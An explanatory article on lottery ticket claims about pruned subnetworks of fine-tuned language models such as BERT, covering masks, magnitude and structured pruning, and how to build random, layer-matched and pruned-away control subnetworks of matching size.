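# Random and pruned-away subnetworks as controls for lottery ticket claims about fine-tuned language models

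## What a lottery ticket claim says and what could make it false

A language model is a neural network that predicts text from other text. Its predictions depend on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps to reduce errors. Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model is trained on a huge body of general text, for instance by predicting words that its developers have blanked out. In fine-tuning, the developers train the pre-trained model further on one narrower task, such as telling whether a film review is favourable. BERT, a 2018 Google model with about 110 million weights in its standard size, helped make this approach common.

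Fine-tuning normally trains the whole network. Researchers who study lottery tickets report that a small selected part of the network, trained alone, does as well as the whole. They call that part a winning ticket. Only a comparison with other parts can show whether it is special or whether almost any part of that size would have done as well.

### Masks and pruning

A mask marks out a subnetwork. It is a list of ones and zeros with an entry for each weight: a one keeps the weight, a zero removes it. Suppose that one layer of a fine-tuned model has just twelve weights, in a matrix $W$, and that $m$ is the mask:

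$$
W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.1&0.3&-0.6\\0.05&0.9&-0.2&0.4\\-0.7&0.02&0.5&-0.15\end{pmatrix}\quad
m=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad
m\odot W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0&0&-0.6\\0&0.9&0&0.4\\-0.7&0&0.5&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so every weight whose mask entry is zero becomes zero. Density is the share of weights inside the mask, here six out of twelve, or 50%. Sparsity is one minus density.

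This mask comes from magnitude pruning, which removes the individual weights with the smallest absolute values. A weight's sign doesn't matter, so pruning keeps −0.7 and removes 0.3. The idea is that a weight close to zero adds little to any sum it enters.

Structured pruning removes whole components. In BERT these are the attention heads, which let each word draw on other words in the passage, and the MLP blocks, small feed-forward networks that then process each word's representation. Standard BERT has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block, so a structured mask needs only 156 entries. A head has no single magnitude to rank it by, so Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, gave each component an importance score, which measures how much the model's error changes, on average, when that component's mask entry changes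 slightly. At each step they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of the heads and one MLP block, and in later steps only heads or only blocks, for as long as the model kept 90% of its full performance.

### The hypothesis and the original procedure

Engineers had long known that a trained network can often lose 90% of its weights with little loss of accuracy, but training the pruned network from scratch worked badly. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, traced much of this problem to the starting weights. When they reset the remaining weights to their original random values, the pruned network learned well. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

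They also state the hypothesis in symbols. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights. The full network reaches its lowest validation loss (its error on data held back from training) at step $j$, with test accuracy $a$. A mask $m$ of zeros and ones selects the subnetwork $m\odot\theta_0$, which reaches its own lowest validation loss at step $j'$, with test accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis is that there is a mask with far fewer ones than the network has weights for which $j'\le j$ and $a'\ge a$.

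The procedure for finding such a mask runs as follows.

1. Give the network random starting weights $\theta_0$.
2. Train it.
3. Prune the smallest trained weights, which yields the mask $m$.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$.
5. Retrain the subnetwork alone, with the pruned weights held at zero.

One pass through these steps is one-shot pruning. Frankle and Carbin mostly preferred the iterative version, which prunes a modest share (20%, say), resets, trains again and prunes again. It costs many training runs and finds smaller tickets. On LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits, the ticket at 21% density reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network, and a ticket at 3.6% density still performed about as well as the original. (A trap for anyone who opens the paper: its authors use "sparsity" for the share of weights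 that remain, which is density here.)

The procedure worked poorly on larger networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested it on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The subnetwork it found reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network, while a random mask of the same size reached 73.1%. Resetting the weights to their values from shortly after training began, a step known as rewinding, improved the results. Because those values are no longer a lucky random draw, the paper calls such subnetworks "matching" rather than "winning tickets".

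Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, find strong evidence that tickets exist. They also point out that nobody has a practical way to find them before training, so the hoped-for savings have not arrived. They quote Jonathan Frankle saying in 2023 that people should no longer work on lottery tickets as a research area, though the work still had lessons for how to do science.

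### What counts as a ticket in a pre-trained model

A pre-trained model has no random starting point worth going back to. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, adapted the definitions by letting $\theta_0$ stand for the pre-trained weights. Write $f(x;\theta,\gamma)$ for the model's output on input $x$, where $\gamma$ holds the weights of a small output layer that each task adds. Write $\mathcal{A}^{\mathcal{T}}_t$ for training on task $\mathcal{T}$ for $t$ steps, and $\epsilon^{\mathcal{T}}$ for the score on that task, where higher is better. A subnetwork with mask $m$ and weights $\theta$ is matching if

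$$
\epsilon^{\mathcal{T}}\big(\mathcal{A}^{\mathcal{T}}_t(f(x;m\odot\theta,\gamma))\big)\;\ge\;\epsilon^{\mathcal{T}}\big(\mathcal{A}^{\mathcal{T}}_t(f(x;\theta_0,\gamma))\big).
$$

In other words, the subnetwork scores at least as high as the full model when both are trained in the same way. It is a winning ticket if, in addition, $\theta=\theta_0$, so that the surviving weights start from their pre-trained values. From here on, "retraining" means resetting a subnetwork to those values and fine-tuning it alone.

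The definition of a winning ticket includes the training recipe, and changing the recipe can change whether tickets are found. On VGG-19, another image network, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate (the size of each training adjustment). When they raised the rate gradually from zero at the start of training, they found tickets at densities as low as 1.5%.

In practice, papers relax the "at least as high" requirement because scores vary from run to run, and they relax it by different amounts, so two papers that both report tickets may not have met the same standard. Chen and colleagues accepted a subnetwork whose score lay within one standard deviation of the full model's. Prasanna and colleagues used a much weaker requirement, pruning down to 90% of the full model's performance. *One Loop, Two Gains* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2026) includes a margin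 in the definition itself.

### Four claims that often travel together

That inequality compares only the ticket with the full model, but papers on tickets tend to conflate four claims. The sufficiency claim is that a sparse subnetwork can match the full model. The advantage claim is that this mask is better than others of its size. The uniqueness claim is that it is the only good mask. The location claim is that it shows where the model stores a skill.

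A high score for the ticket supports sufficiency but nothing else on the list. Chen and colleagues found a BERT subnetwork at 30% density that scored 82.6 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 82.4 for the full model. This is good evidence that 30% of the weights can be enough, but it would be equally good evidence if every other mask of that size also scored 82.6. Even the toy matrix above has 924 possible masks with six ones, and scoring one of them doesn't show how the other 923 would score.

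A ticket's advantage over random masks can hold at one density and fail at another. Frankle and colleagues tested this in two image networks, using the best rewinding point for each subnetwork. In ResNet-20, random masks matched the full network as long as more than 80% of the weights remained. Between 80% and 13.4%, only magnitude-pruned masks matched, and below that neither kind did. In VGG-16, random masks matched down to 16.8%. The team calls sparsities at which random masks also match "trivial". At 50% density, then, the ticket matches the full network in both cases, but this shows a modest benefit from selecting the weights in ResNet-20 and none in VGG-16.

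A mask can outperform the average random mask even when many other masks do just as well. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides an example from a model that classifies sprays of particles in physics experiments. The chosen subnetwork, six of the model's sixteen attention heads, scored 0.953 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The average for 200 random sets of six heads was 0.869, but eight of those sets scored at least as well as the chosen one. There are 8,008 ways to pick six heads from sixteen, so if the sample is representative, about 320 sets are at least as good as the chosen one.

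Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, tested directly whether a winning ticket is unique in small image networks. They ran the whole procedure five times from identical starting weights but let other sources of chance vary, such as the order of the training data. Each run produced a different ticket, and any two tickets overlapped about as much as two random masks would. The newest evidence comes from reinforcement learning on language models, where training rewards answers that a program can check. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained only a random 1% of the weights. They tried twenty such masks, which had almost no weights in common, and training with nearly all of them worked as well as full training.

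Both papers present the 2018 hypothesis as a claim about a single subnetwork, which seems a little unfair. Frankle and Carbin wrote that a suitable mask exists, so there could be millions, and they conjectured that large networks train easily because they contain many potential tickets. These results are evidence against the claim that the subnetwork is unique, which readers often add to the hypothesis themselves.

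Retraining lets a subnetwork learn the task anew, so its success shows that those weights can learn the task, not that the fully fine-tuned model's skill is located in them. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* and offer a different test, grafting. They copy the fine-tuned values of a small set of weights into the pre-trained model, leave every other weight unchanged, and do no further training. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, grafting about 0.01% of the weights recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. When they instead set the remaining weights to zero, as lottery ticket work does, and skipped the retraining, even sets containing 90% of the weights failed at the task.

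*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) argues from a small artificial network that a ticket preserves a favourable arrangement of features, which different sets of weights could supply. If this also holds for real models, a list of surviving weights is the wrong place to look for a skill. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the evidence comes from a toy setting.

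### The rival explanation behind each control

Claiming more than sufficiency requires ruling out some more mundane explanation for the ticket's success. A control is a subnetwork built so that it would score as well as the ticket if that explanation were true.

| Control | How it differs from the ticket | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | Same size, but chance picks the weights | Any subnetwork of that size would do |
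| Pruned-away control | Built from the weights that pruning discarded | The discarded weights would do as well |
| Random reinitialisation | Same mask, fresh random starting values | The starting values do not matter |

Frankle and Carbin used two of these controls from the outset. They trained randomly sampled sparse networks, which learned more slowly and ended up less accurate the sparser they were. They also reinitialised each ticket three times, keeping its mask but drawing new starting weights. At 21% density, the original LeNet ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the reinitialised version and was half a percentage point more accurate.

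An appendix to their paper compares the two controls. On LeNet, the reinitialised tickets beat the random sparse networks, but on the convolutional networks there was no significant difference. There, a ticket's mask without its original starting values worked about as well as a random mask. Frankle's later doctoral thesis, also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, accordingly describes tickets as depending on structure and initialisation in combination.

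Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) disputed the part about starting values in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They trained image networks slimmed by structured pruning from fresh random weights. With the same computing budget as the large model, a slimmed VGG-16 trained this way reached 93.78% accuracy, against 93.41% for one that kept its inherited weights. They also found that the winning tickets' starting values brought no improvement when the learning rate was well chosen. Frankle and Carbin replied that this holds for VGG-19 with up to 80% of the weights removed, but that reinitialised networks fall well behind after heavier pruning. Liu and colleagues themselves found that, when individual weights were pruned, networks trained from fresh weights fell short on ImageNet, the largest dataset they tried.

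Randomly reinitialising a pre-trained model erases everything it learned in pre-training, so a poor score is expected and gives little evidence about the mask. The random and pruned-away controls are more useful for claims about fine-tuning because they keep the pre-trained values and change only which weights survive.

Those two controls test different things. A random mask at 50% density will, on average, include half of the ticket's own weights. If it scores well, it may be that any weights would do, or that half the ticket is enough. Prasanna and colleagues suggested the second explanation when random sets of BERT's heads and MLP blocks did about as well as the selected ones. They also built what they called "bad" subnetworks, starting from the components that pruning had removed.

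A random control of the same size as the ticket can still differ from it in how its weights are spread across layers, because pruning often removes far more weights from some layers than from others. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) studies the small parts of language models that predict the next word from the current one alone. It controls for this difference by matching its random subnetworks to the subnetworks under test in how their weights are distributed across the model's blocks.

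## Drawing random subnetworks of equal size

Describing a control as a random subnetwork of the same size as the ticket leaves open what to draw, where to draw it from, how to measure size and how to spread the draw over the layers. Two researchers can therefore build very different controls for the same ticket, and their choices can determine whether the ticket looks special by comparison.

### The procedure

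1. Choose the unit. Use the one that the pruning method removed: single weights for magnitude pruning, heads and MLP blocks for structured pruning.
2. Fix the pool, which is the set of units open to the draw. It should hold exactly the units that the pruning method was free to remove.
3. Count the ticket's units and the weights inside them.
4. Decide whether the control must match only the ticket's total or also its density in every weight matrix.
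5. Give each unit in the pool a random number between 0 and 1, and keep the units with the highest numbers until the control is as large as the ticket. To match the density of every matrix, do this separately in each one.
6. Count the weights in the finished control, in total and matrix by matrix, and compare them with the ticket's.

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) use random numbers in this way over a whole network at once. When the draw is uniform over single weights, every large matrix ends up with nearly the same density. From a matrix of $n$ weights, a draw at density $d$ selects $dn$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{nd(1-d)}$. Each matrix in BERT's attention layers has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. At 30% density, a draw selects 176,947 of these on average, with a standard deviation of about 350, or 0.06% of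 the matrix.

A model has far fewer heads than weights, so chance has more effect on a random draw of heads. If a control contains 72 of BERT's 144 heads, a layer keeps six of its twelve on average, but four or eight would be common. One reason to make several draws is that a single draw of heads can be unlucky, which hardly ever happens with a draw of individual weights.

It is easy to draw a random subnetwork from the wrong pool of weights. Prasanna and colleagues left BERT's embeddings, the table that turns words into lists of numbers, out of their magnitude pruning. BERT's heads and MLP blocks hold about 85 million of its 110 million weights, and most of the rest are embeddings. Suppose a ticket keeps half of those 85 million weights and all of the embeddings. If the control instead keeps 42.5 million weights drawn at random from all 110 million, only about 33 million of them will be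 in the heads and blocks, and the embeddings will lose 61% of their weights. If this control then performed worse than the ticket, the damaged embeddings could be the reason, so the result wouldn't show that the ticket's choice of weights mattered.

If pruning spared the small output layer that fine-tuning adds, that layer should stay out of the pool too, because a uniform draw would remove about the same share of it as of every other layer. In image networks, Frankle and colleagues found that every method they tested except random pruning removed a smaller share of the output layer than of the other layers. They suggest that these few weights are unusually important because they control the outputs directly.

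Even a correct count of the weights a mask keeps can overstate how many contribute to the subnetwork's output. A kept weight can contribute nothing because pruning has removed every weight that fed the unit it reads from. In an appendix, Frankle and colleagues therefore analyse "effective" sparsity, which accounts for these cut-off weights. They also warn that an unlucky draw could disconnect a network entirely, although this never happened in their experiments.

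### One MLP block weighs as much as 24 heads

Structured pruning makes "equal size" ambiguous, because BERT's components differ so much in size. Each head has four matrices of 64 by 768 weights, and each MLP block has two of 768 by 3,072. Leaving out the small bias terms,

$$
\text{head}=4\times64\times768=196{,}608,\qquad
\text{MLP block}=2\times768\times3072=4{,}718{,}592 .
$$

One block therefore equals exactly 24 heads. The twelve blocks hold two thirds of the weights in the pool, although they make up only 12 of its 156 components. Here are five subnetworks with 78 components each, half of the total:

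| Heads | MLP blocks | Weights | Share of the pool's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0 | 15.3 million | 18% |
| 74 | 4 | 33.4 million | 39% |
| 72 | 6 | 42.5 million | 50% |
| 70 | 8 | 51.5 million | 61% |
| 66 | 12 | 69.6 million | 82% |

The draws in the top and bottom rows are very rare, but those in the second and fourth are not. When 78 components are drawn at random regardless of type, about 37% of draws contain four or fewer blocks, or eight or more. Two controls drawn this way can easily differ by ten million weights.

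Repeating the draw averages out this noise but does not remove bias. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned heads and blocks together, about 49% of the heads and 75% of the blocks survived. That is roughly 71 heads and nine blocks, or 51% of the components but 66% of the weights. Random sets of 80 components would contain only 51% of the weights on average, so the typical control would have the same number of components as the selected subnetwork but about 13 million fewer weights. Prasanna and colleagues define their random subnetworks as having the same size as the selected ones, with elements sampled from the full model, which could mean matching by components or by weights.

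Drawing heads and MLP blocks separately, with as many of each as the ticket has, matches both the number of components and the number of weights, because all heads are the same size and so are all blocks. Matching only the number of weights would allow one block to be swapped for 24 heads. Unlike MLP blocks, heads move information between words, so the two subnetworks could then differ a good deal in what they can learn.

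### Three ways to randomise a ticket

A random control should scramble only one property of the ticket. Let layer $\ell$ have $n_\ell$ weights, of which the ticket contains $k_\ell$, and write $N=\sum_\ell n_\ell$ and $K=\sum_\ell k_\ell$ for the totals. A uniform random control picks any $K$ of the $N$ weights, with all $\binom{N}{K}$ masks equally likely. A layer-matched random control picks $k_\ell$ weights in each layer, usually by shuffling the ones and zeros of the ticket's mask within that layer, which leaves $\prod_\ell\binom{n_\ell}{k_\ell}$ possible masks. The reinitialised ticket keeps the original mask but gets new starting weights.

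| Control | Total size | Density of each layer | Choice of weights within a layer | Starting values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | As in the ticket | Nearly equal everywhere | Chance | Original |
| Layer-matched random | As in the ticket | As in the ticket | Chance | Original |
| Reinitialised ticket | As in the ticket | As in the ticket | As in the ticket | New |

The two random masks work best as a pair. Write $S$ for the average score of each kind of subnetwork. Then

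$$
S_{\text{ticket}}-S_{\text{uniform}}
=\big(S_{\text{ticket}}-S_{\text{matched}}\big)+\big(S_{\text{matched}}-S_{\text{uniform}}\big).
$$

The first bracketed term is the benefit of picking these particular weights within each layer. The other is the benefit of dividing the weights among the layers as the ticket does. A study that reports only the uniform control measures the sum of these benefits, not each one separately.

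"Layer" needs a careful definition in a language model, since each of BERT's twelve layers contains several weight matrices. Suppose a ticket keeps 80% of the attention weights in one layer and 35% of the MLP weights. The MLP has twice as many weights as the attention heads combined, so the layer's overall density is 50%. Shuffling across the whole layer would bring both parts to about 50%, and the attention heads would lose more than a third of their surviving weights. Shuffling within each weight matrix keeps the density of each part unchanged.

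Even a layer-matched control differs from the ticket in more than which weights it keeps. In the twelve-weight matrix from the previous section, the mask keeps two weights in every row. If each row feeds one unit of the next layer, every unit still receives some input. Of the 924 masks that keep six weights, 84 leave a row empty and so cut off one unit. The control can score worse for that reason alone.

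A shuffled mask can also score better than the original. Frankle and colleagues saw this with SynFlow, which picks a mask before training based on strong paths through the network. In VGG-16 at 6.9% density, SynFlow removed 52% of units entirely, and shuffling the mask within layers reduced this to 0%. In two of the other networks, shuffled SynFlow masks trained to higher accuracy than the originals at very low densities.

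### When a uniform draw empties a layer

Pruning methods often keep a larger share of the weights in small layers than in large ones, while a uniform random draw keeps about the same share in every layer. For example, a hypothetical network might have one million weights in three layers and a ticket that keeps 1% of them.

| Layer | Weights | In the ticket | In a uniform control, on average | In a layer-matched control |
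|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 20 (1%) | 1,600 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 4,000 (4%) | 1,000 (1%) | 4,000 |
| Last | 898,000 | 4,400 (0.5%) | 8,980 (1%) | 4,400 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The uniform control has as many weights as the ticket in total, but only an eightieth as many in the first layer, where the ticket has 1,600. Drawing more controls would not help, because nearly all of them would have between 7 and 33 weights in that layer. All of the network's input has to pass through those few weights, so the control will probably fail. That failure would not show that the ticket's 1,600 weights are better than another 1,600 from the same layer.

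A drawback of layer-matching is that the control resembles the ticket more closely. In this example, a uniform control shares about 1% of the ticket's weights, while the layer-matched control shares nearly 15%. The overlap is larger because in a layer where the ticket keeps 80% of the weights, a random draw of the same size will include most of the ticket's weights. If the layer-matched control scores well, the overlap may be part of the reason.

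Real networks can be this lopsided. Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019), in *One ticket to win them all*, point out that the first layer of VGG-19 has only 1,792 parameters. At 99% sparsity, a uniform draw leaves 18 of them. The layer has 64 filters, each detecting one kind of pattern in the image, so at least 46 would have no parameters left. Magnitude pruning applied to the whole network at once left this layer relatively dense and removed more from the deeper layers.

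### Layer densities explained many early tickets

Earlier lottery ticket papers had often made their "random" comparison by keeping the ticket's mask and redrawing only the starting values. Morcos and colleagues objected that the mask carries information from the ticket, which could make the comparison score too well. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, using three controls with new starting values. The first kept the ticket's mask intact, the second shuffled it within each layer, and the third shuffled it across the whole network.

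The winning ticket beat all three. Shuffling the mask within layers hurt performance somewhat, and shuffling it across the whole network hurt far more, so much of the mask's benefit came from how it divided weights among layers. Morcos and colleagues still preferred the whole-network shuffle as their standard control, because nobody would know the right layer densities without first finding the ticket. That choice is reasonable for comparing a ticket with an equally small network trained from scratch, but the control is too easy to beat when the claim is that particular weights matter.

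Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, went further and built good masks without looking at any weights. They first examined tickets that start from the original random weights, using masks from magnitude pruning and from SNIP and GraSP, which choose a mask before training. Accuracy did not drop when they rearranged the mask within each layer, or when they chose the mask using scrambled images and random labels, as long as they retrained on proper data. These methods apparently extracted little from the data beyond how many weights each layer should have.

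So the team wrote down layer densities by formula and let chance pick the weights. For layer $\ell$ of an $L$-layer ResNet, they made the density proportional to $(L-\ell+1)^2+(L-\ell+1)$, which falls steadily with depth. For VGG networks they also divided by $\ell^2$, so that it fell faster. They fixed the output layer at 30% and scaled the other densities to reach the desired total. At 5% density on CIFAR-10, the retrained networks reached these accuracies:

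| Mask | VGG-19 | ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket from magnitude pruning | 93.39% | 91.37% |
| Random, density falls with depth | 93.42% | 91.60% |
| Random, equal density in every layer | 89.79% | 90.06% |
| Random, density rises with depth | 90.29% | 10.00% |

The VGG-19 ticket beats the equal-density masks by 3.6 points, which would look like a real discovery if they were the only control. The advantage disappears against random masks with sensible layer densities. This is striking because those densities came from a few simple formulas that Su and colleagues had hardly tuned.

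Frankle and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in the same year, with experiments that included ImageNet. They tested SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning on untrained networks. For every method, accuracy stayed the same or improved when they shuffled the mask within layers, and also when they drew new starting weights. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) offers a partial explanation, which is that these operations barely change the distribution of the surviving weights in each layer. Before training, a layer's weights are all drawn from one distribution, so there may be little to distinguish good weights from bad ones.

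### Training makes the choice of weights matter

Masks chosen after training behave differently. When Frankle and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to a trained ResNet-20, the subnetwork matched the full network down to 26.2% density. When they shuffled the mask within each layer, it matched only down to 51%. Shuffling kept each layer's density the same, so the difference between 51% and 26.2% density came from which individual weights were kept.

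When the team pruned by magnitude at many points during training, shuffling began to reduce accuracy after about 5,000 steps in ResNet-20 and 10,000 in VGG-16, still early in training. Layer densities also poorly predicted the quality of masks chosen before training. In ResNet-20, SynFlow removed less than 30% of the early layers and GraSP more than 60%, yet the best and worst of the four methods finished within a percentage point of each other. Keeping a good proportion of weights in each layer seems to help up to a point, beyond which it matters which weights are kept.

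Su and colleagues found the same difference. On ResNet-32 at 10% density, a ticket that kept its trained weights and was trained again reached 94.14% accuracy. When they shuffled the surviving values within each layer, accuracy fell to 92.38%, about the level of a ticket reset to its original random weights. They suggest that this also explains their apparent disagreement with Morcos and colleagues, who used rewinding and found that shuffling within layers did some harm.

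The results of all these comparisons can depend on the learning rate and length of training. In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-20 at a low learning rate and compared tickets with reinitialised tickets. With about 78 passes through the data, the ticket scored 87.1% and the reinitialised version 80.3%, a gap of 6.8 points. With 160 passes, they scored 87.4% and 82.9%, a gap of 4.5 points. At a learning rate twenty times higher, the full network did much better, and the ticket no longer had a clear advantage over the reinitialised version.

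They therefore proposed a stricter definition. A ticket must come close to the full network trained with its best recipe, and it must clearly beat the reinitialised ticket trained at the learning rate that suits that control best. It must also beat a small dense network with the same depth and number of weights as the ticket but narrower layers and no mask. Ma and colleagues tried several architectures on data sets up to the size of ImageNet and found no clear case that met all the conditions. Many tickets did pass a looser version, which compares them with a full network trained at the same, possibly poor, learning rate. The definition is strict, but it seems hard to argue against giving a control its own best learning rate, since otherwise the ticket may do better only because the researchers tuned the training for it.

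### A newer method that beats the layer-matched control

By 2025 the layer shuffle had become a test that a new method should pass. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, argue that SNIP and similar methods fail it because they score each weight separately, even though a weight's value depends on which others are kept. Their method trains the network briefly, freezes the weights and gives each one a probability of being kept. It then adjusts all the probabilities together so that the sparse network's outputs resemble the full network's, and keeps the weights with the highest probabilities.

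They compared the resulting tickets with two controls in ResNet-20 and VGG-16. One was the layer shuffle. The other, which closely resembles the pruned-away control, inverted the scores and kept the weights with the lowest probabilities. Averaged over three runs, the tickets beat both controls, especially at low densities. All the methods whose layer densities they compared, except random pruning, divided the weights among the layers in roughly the same way, so the advantage must come largely from the individual weights.

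Inverting a method's scores is a useful additional control. When Frankle and colleagues inverted GraSP's scores on untrained networks, keeping the weights with the worst scores, accuracy surprisingly did not change. The original mask's good accuracy was therefore not evidence for the theory behind GraSP's ranking.

Arora and Teuscher's tickets outperform their controls but do worse than the full network. At 0.7% density, their ResNet-20 ticket reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for the standard lottery ticket procedure and 92.1% for the full network. Their method still does worse than the full network at densities where the standard procedure matches it. These results are good evidence for the advantage claim from the previous section, at densities where the sufficiency claim is false.

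### What carries over to language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Arora and Teuscher write that most lottery ticket research is still confined to image classification, and they leave open whether their method's advantages extend to language. The logic of the controls also applies to language models, since it depends only on counting, but the effects may differ in size.

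A fine-tuned language model probably resembles the trained image networks more than the untrained ones. Large image networks need some early training before tickets appear, and Chen and colleagues connect the two cases by describing that training as a kind of pre-training. BERT has been pre-trained for a very long time, so individual weights should matter in it and a layer shuffle should hurt performance. This is an argument by analogy, but a layer-matched control would test it directly.

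New starting weights are harder to define for BERT, because its pre-trained weights do not come from a known distribution that can be sampled again. Chen and colleagues therefore substituted either random weights or the pre-trained values shuffled within each layer. Shuffling preserves each layer's distribution of values but changes their positions. On MNLI, the ticket's mask scored 61.0 with random weights and 70.1 with shuffled ones, compared with 82.6 for the ticket itself. Preserving the distribution evidently helps, but most of the benefit of pre-training depends on each value being in its original position.

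The first layer is less likely to be left with too few weights in BERT than in VGG-19, because all twelve of BERT's layers have the same size and shape. Magnitude pruning also removed weights fairly evenly across BERT. On one task, Prasanna and colleagues found that every head and MLP block lost between 42% and 57% of its weights, with the earlier layers losing more. A uniform draw at the same overall density would come within about ten percentage points of the ticket's density in every component. If the ticket still outperformed the random subnetwork by a wide margin, layer densities would be an unlikely explanation. At 10% density, the ticket's weights could be spread much less evenly, so the layer-matched control becomes more important as the ticket gets smaller.

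BERT has one MLP block per layer, so under structured pruning, a control that matches the ticket layer by layer must contain exactly the ticket's MLP blocks, and only the attention heads can vary. The practical choice is to draw the MLP blocks from the whole model instead. For a ticket with nine of the twelve blocks, there are 220 possible sets, and each includes at least six of the ticket's nine.

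## Building a control from the pruned-away weights when sizes do not match

Because a random control usually shares some of its weights with the ticket, that overlap might explain a good score. The point of a pruned-away control is to rule this out. It starts from the leftover, which is everything in the pool that pruning removed, and its mask has a one wherever the ticket's mask has a zero. For the twelve-weight matrix from the first section,

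$$
(1-m)\odot W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.1&0.3&0\\0.05&0&-0.2&0\\0&0.02&0&-0.15\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Here the ticket and the leftover have six weights each. At any density other than 50%, they differ in size, and every way of matching their sizes introduces its own bias.

### Why test the weights that pruning discarded

If a ticket contains the parts of a model that matter for a task, the remaining parts should do badly without it. Retraining those remaining parts is the harshest test of this claim, because the pruning method ranked them lowest. Prasanna and colleagues made the test harsher by choosing their masks and scoring their subnetworks on the same examples, so the remaining parts of BERT were the ones least useful for those examples.

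Some evidence suggests that a leftover will do well anyway. Grosse and Backes found tickets that overlapped no more than chance would predict. With that little overlap, if two tickets each have 20% density, 80% of the second lies in the leftover of the first. They also checked whether their tickets were the same network with the units reordered within layers, which doesn't change what a network computes, and found that they were not.

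If the leftover weights perform as well as the ticket, that is strong evidence against the idea that only the ticket contains the weights that matter. If they perform worse, that is weaker evidence for the ticket, because a ticket can beat the worst weights in a model and still be no better than average ones. Comparing the ticket with a random subnetwork of the same size tests whether it is better than average. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) used both kinds of control on four small image networks. It paired each rule for choosing weights with its opposite, such as keeping the largest trained weights and keeping the smallest. In the three pairs based on the size of the weights before or after training, whenever one rule beat random masks, its opposite did worse than random. Those rankings therefore identified worse-than-average weights as well as better-than-average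 ones.

Even when the leftover and the ticket have the same number of weights, the leftover's weights are smaller, because magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones. In the matrix above, their average absolute value is 0.14, against 0.65 for the ticket's. A subnetwork with such small weights passes on weak signals when retraining begins, so it may learn badly even if its connections are as useful as the ticket's.

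### The sizes agree only at 50% density

If the pool holds $N$ weights and the ticket has density $s$ within the pool, the ticket has $sN$ weights and the leftover has $(1-s)N$. The two sizes are equal only when $s=\tfrac12$.

Above one half, the leftover is too small. A control as large as the ticket has to borrow the difference from the ticket itself:

$$
sN-(1-s)N=(2s-1)N,\qquad
\text{borrowed share of the control}=\frac{(2s-1)N}{sN}=\frac{2s-1}{s}.
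$$

Two masks with $sN$ ones each must overlap in at least $(2s-1)N$ positions, however the weights are chosen, because they have $2sN$ ones between them and the pool has only $N$ positions.

Below one half, the leftover is $(1-s)/s$ times as large as the ticket, and there is no need to borrow.

| Ticket density | Leftover, relative to the ticket | Ticket weights in a size-matched pruned-away control | Ticket weights in a random control, on average |
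|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 9 times | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | Equal | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.67 times | 33% | 60% |
| 70% | 0.43 times | 57% | 70% |
| 80% | 0.25 times | 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.11 times | 89% | 90% |

The last two columns are furthest apart at 50% density. Above that, the difference between them is

$$
s-\frac{2s-1}{s}=\frac{(1-s)^2}{s},
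$$

which is 27 percentage points at 60% density, 13 at 70% and only one at 90%. A pruned-away control for a very dense ticket is thus almost an ordinary random control under another name. The same happens at the other end of the table, where a random control contains hardly any of the ticket to begin with.

A stricter standard for calling a subnetwork a ticket can leave fewer pruned-away weights for building the control. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, Chen and colleagues found a ticket at 10% density when they accepted scores within one standard deviation of the full model's. When they required the ticket to equal or beat the full model, the smallest one had 30% density, so the pruned-away weights fell from nine times the ticket's size to 2.3 times. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, the stricter standard raised the density from 60% to 80%. A size-matched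 control would then have to take 75% of its weights from the ticket instead of 33%.

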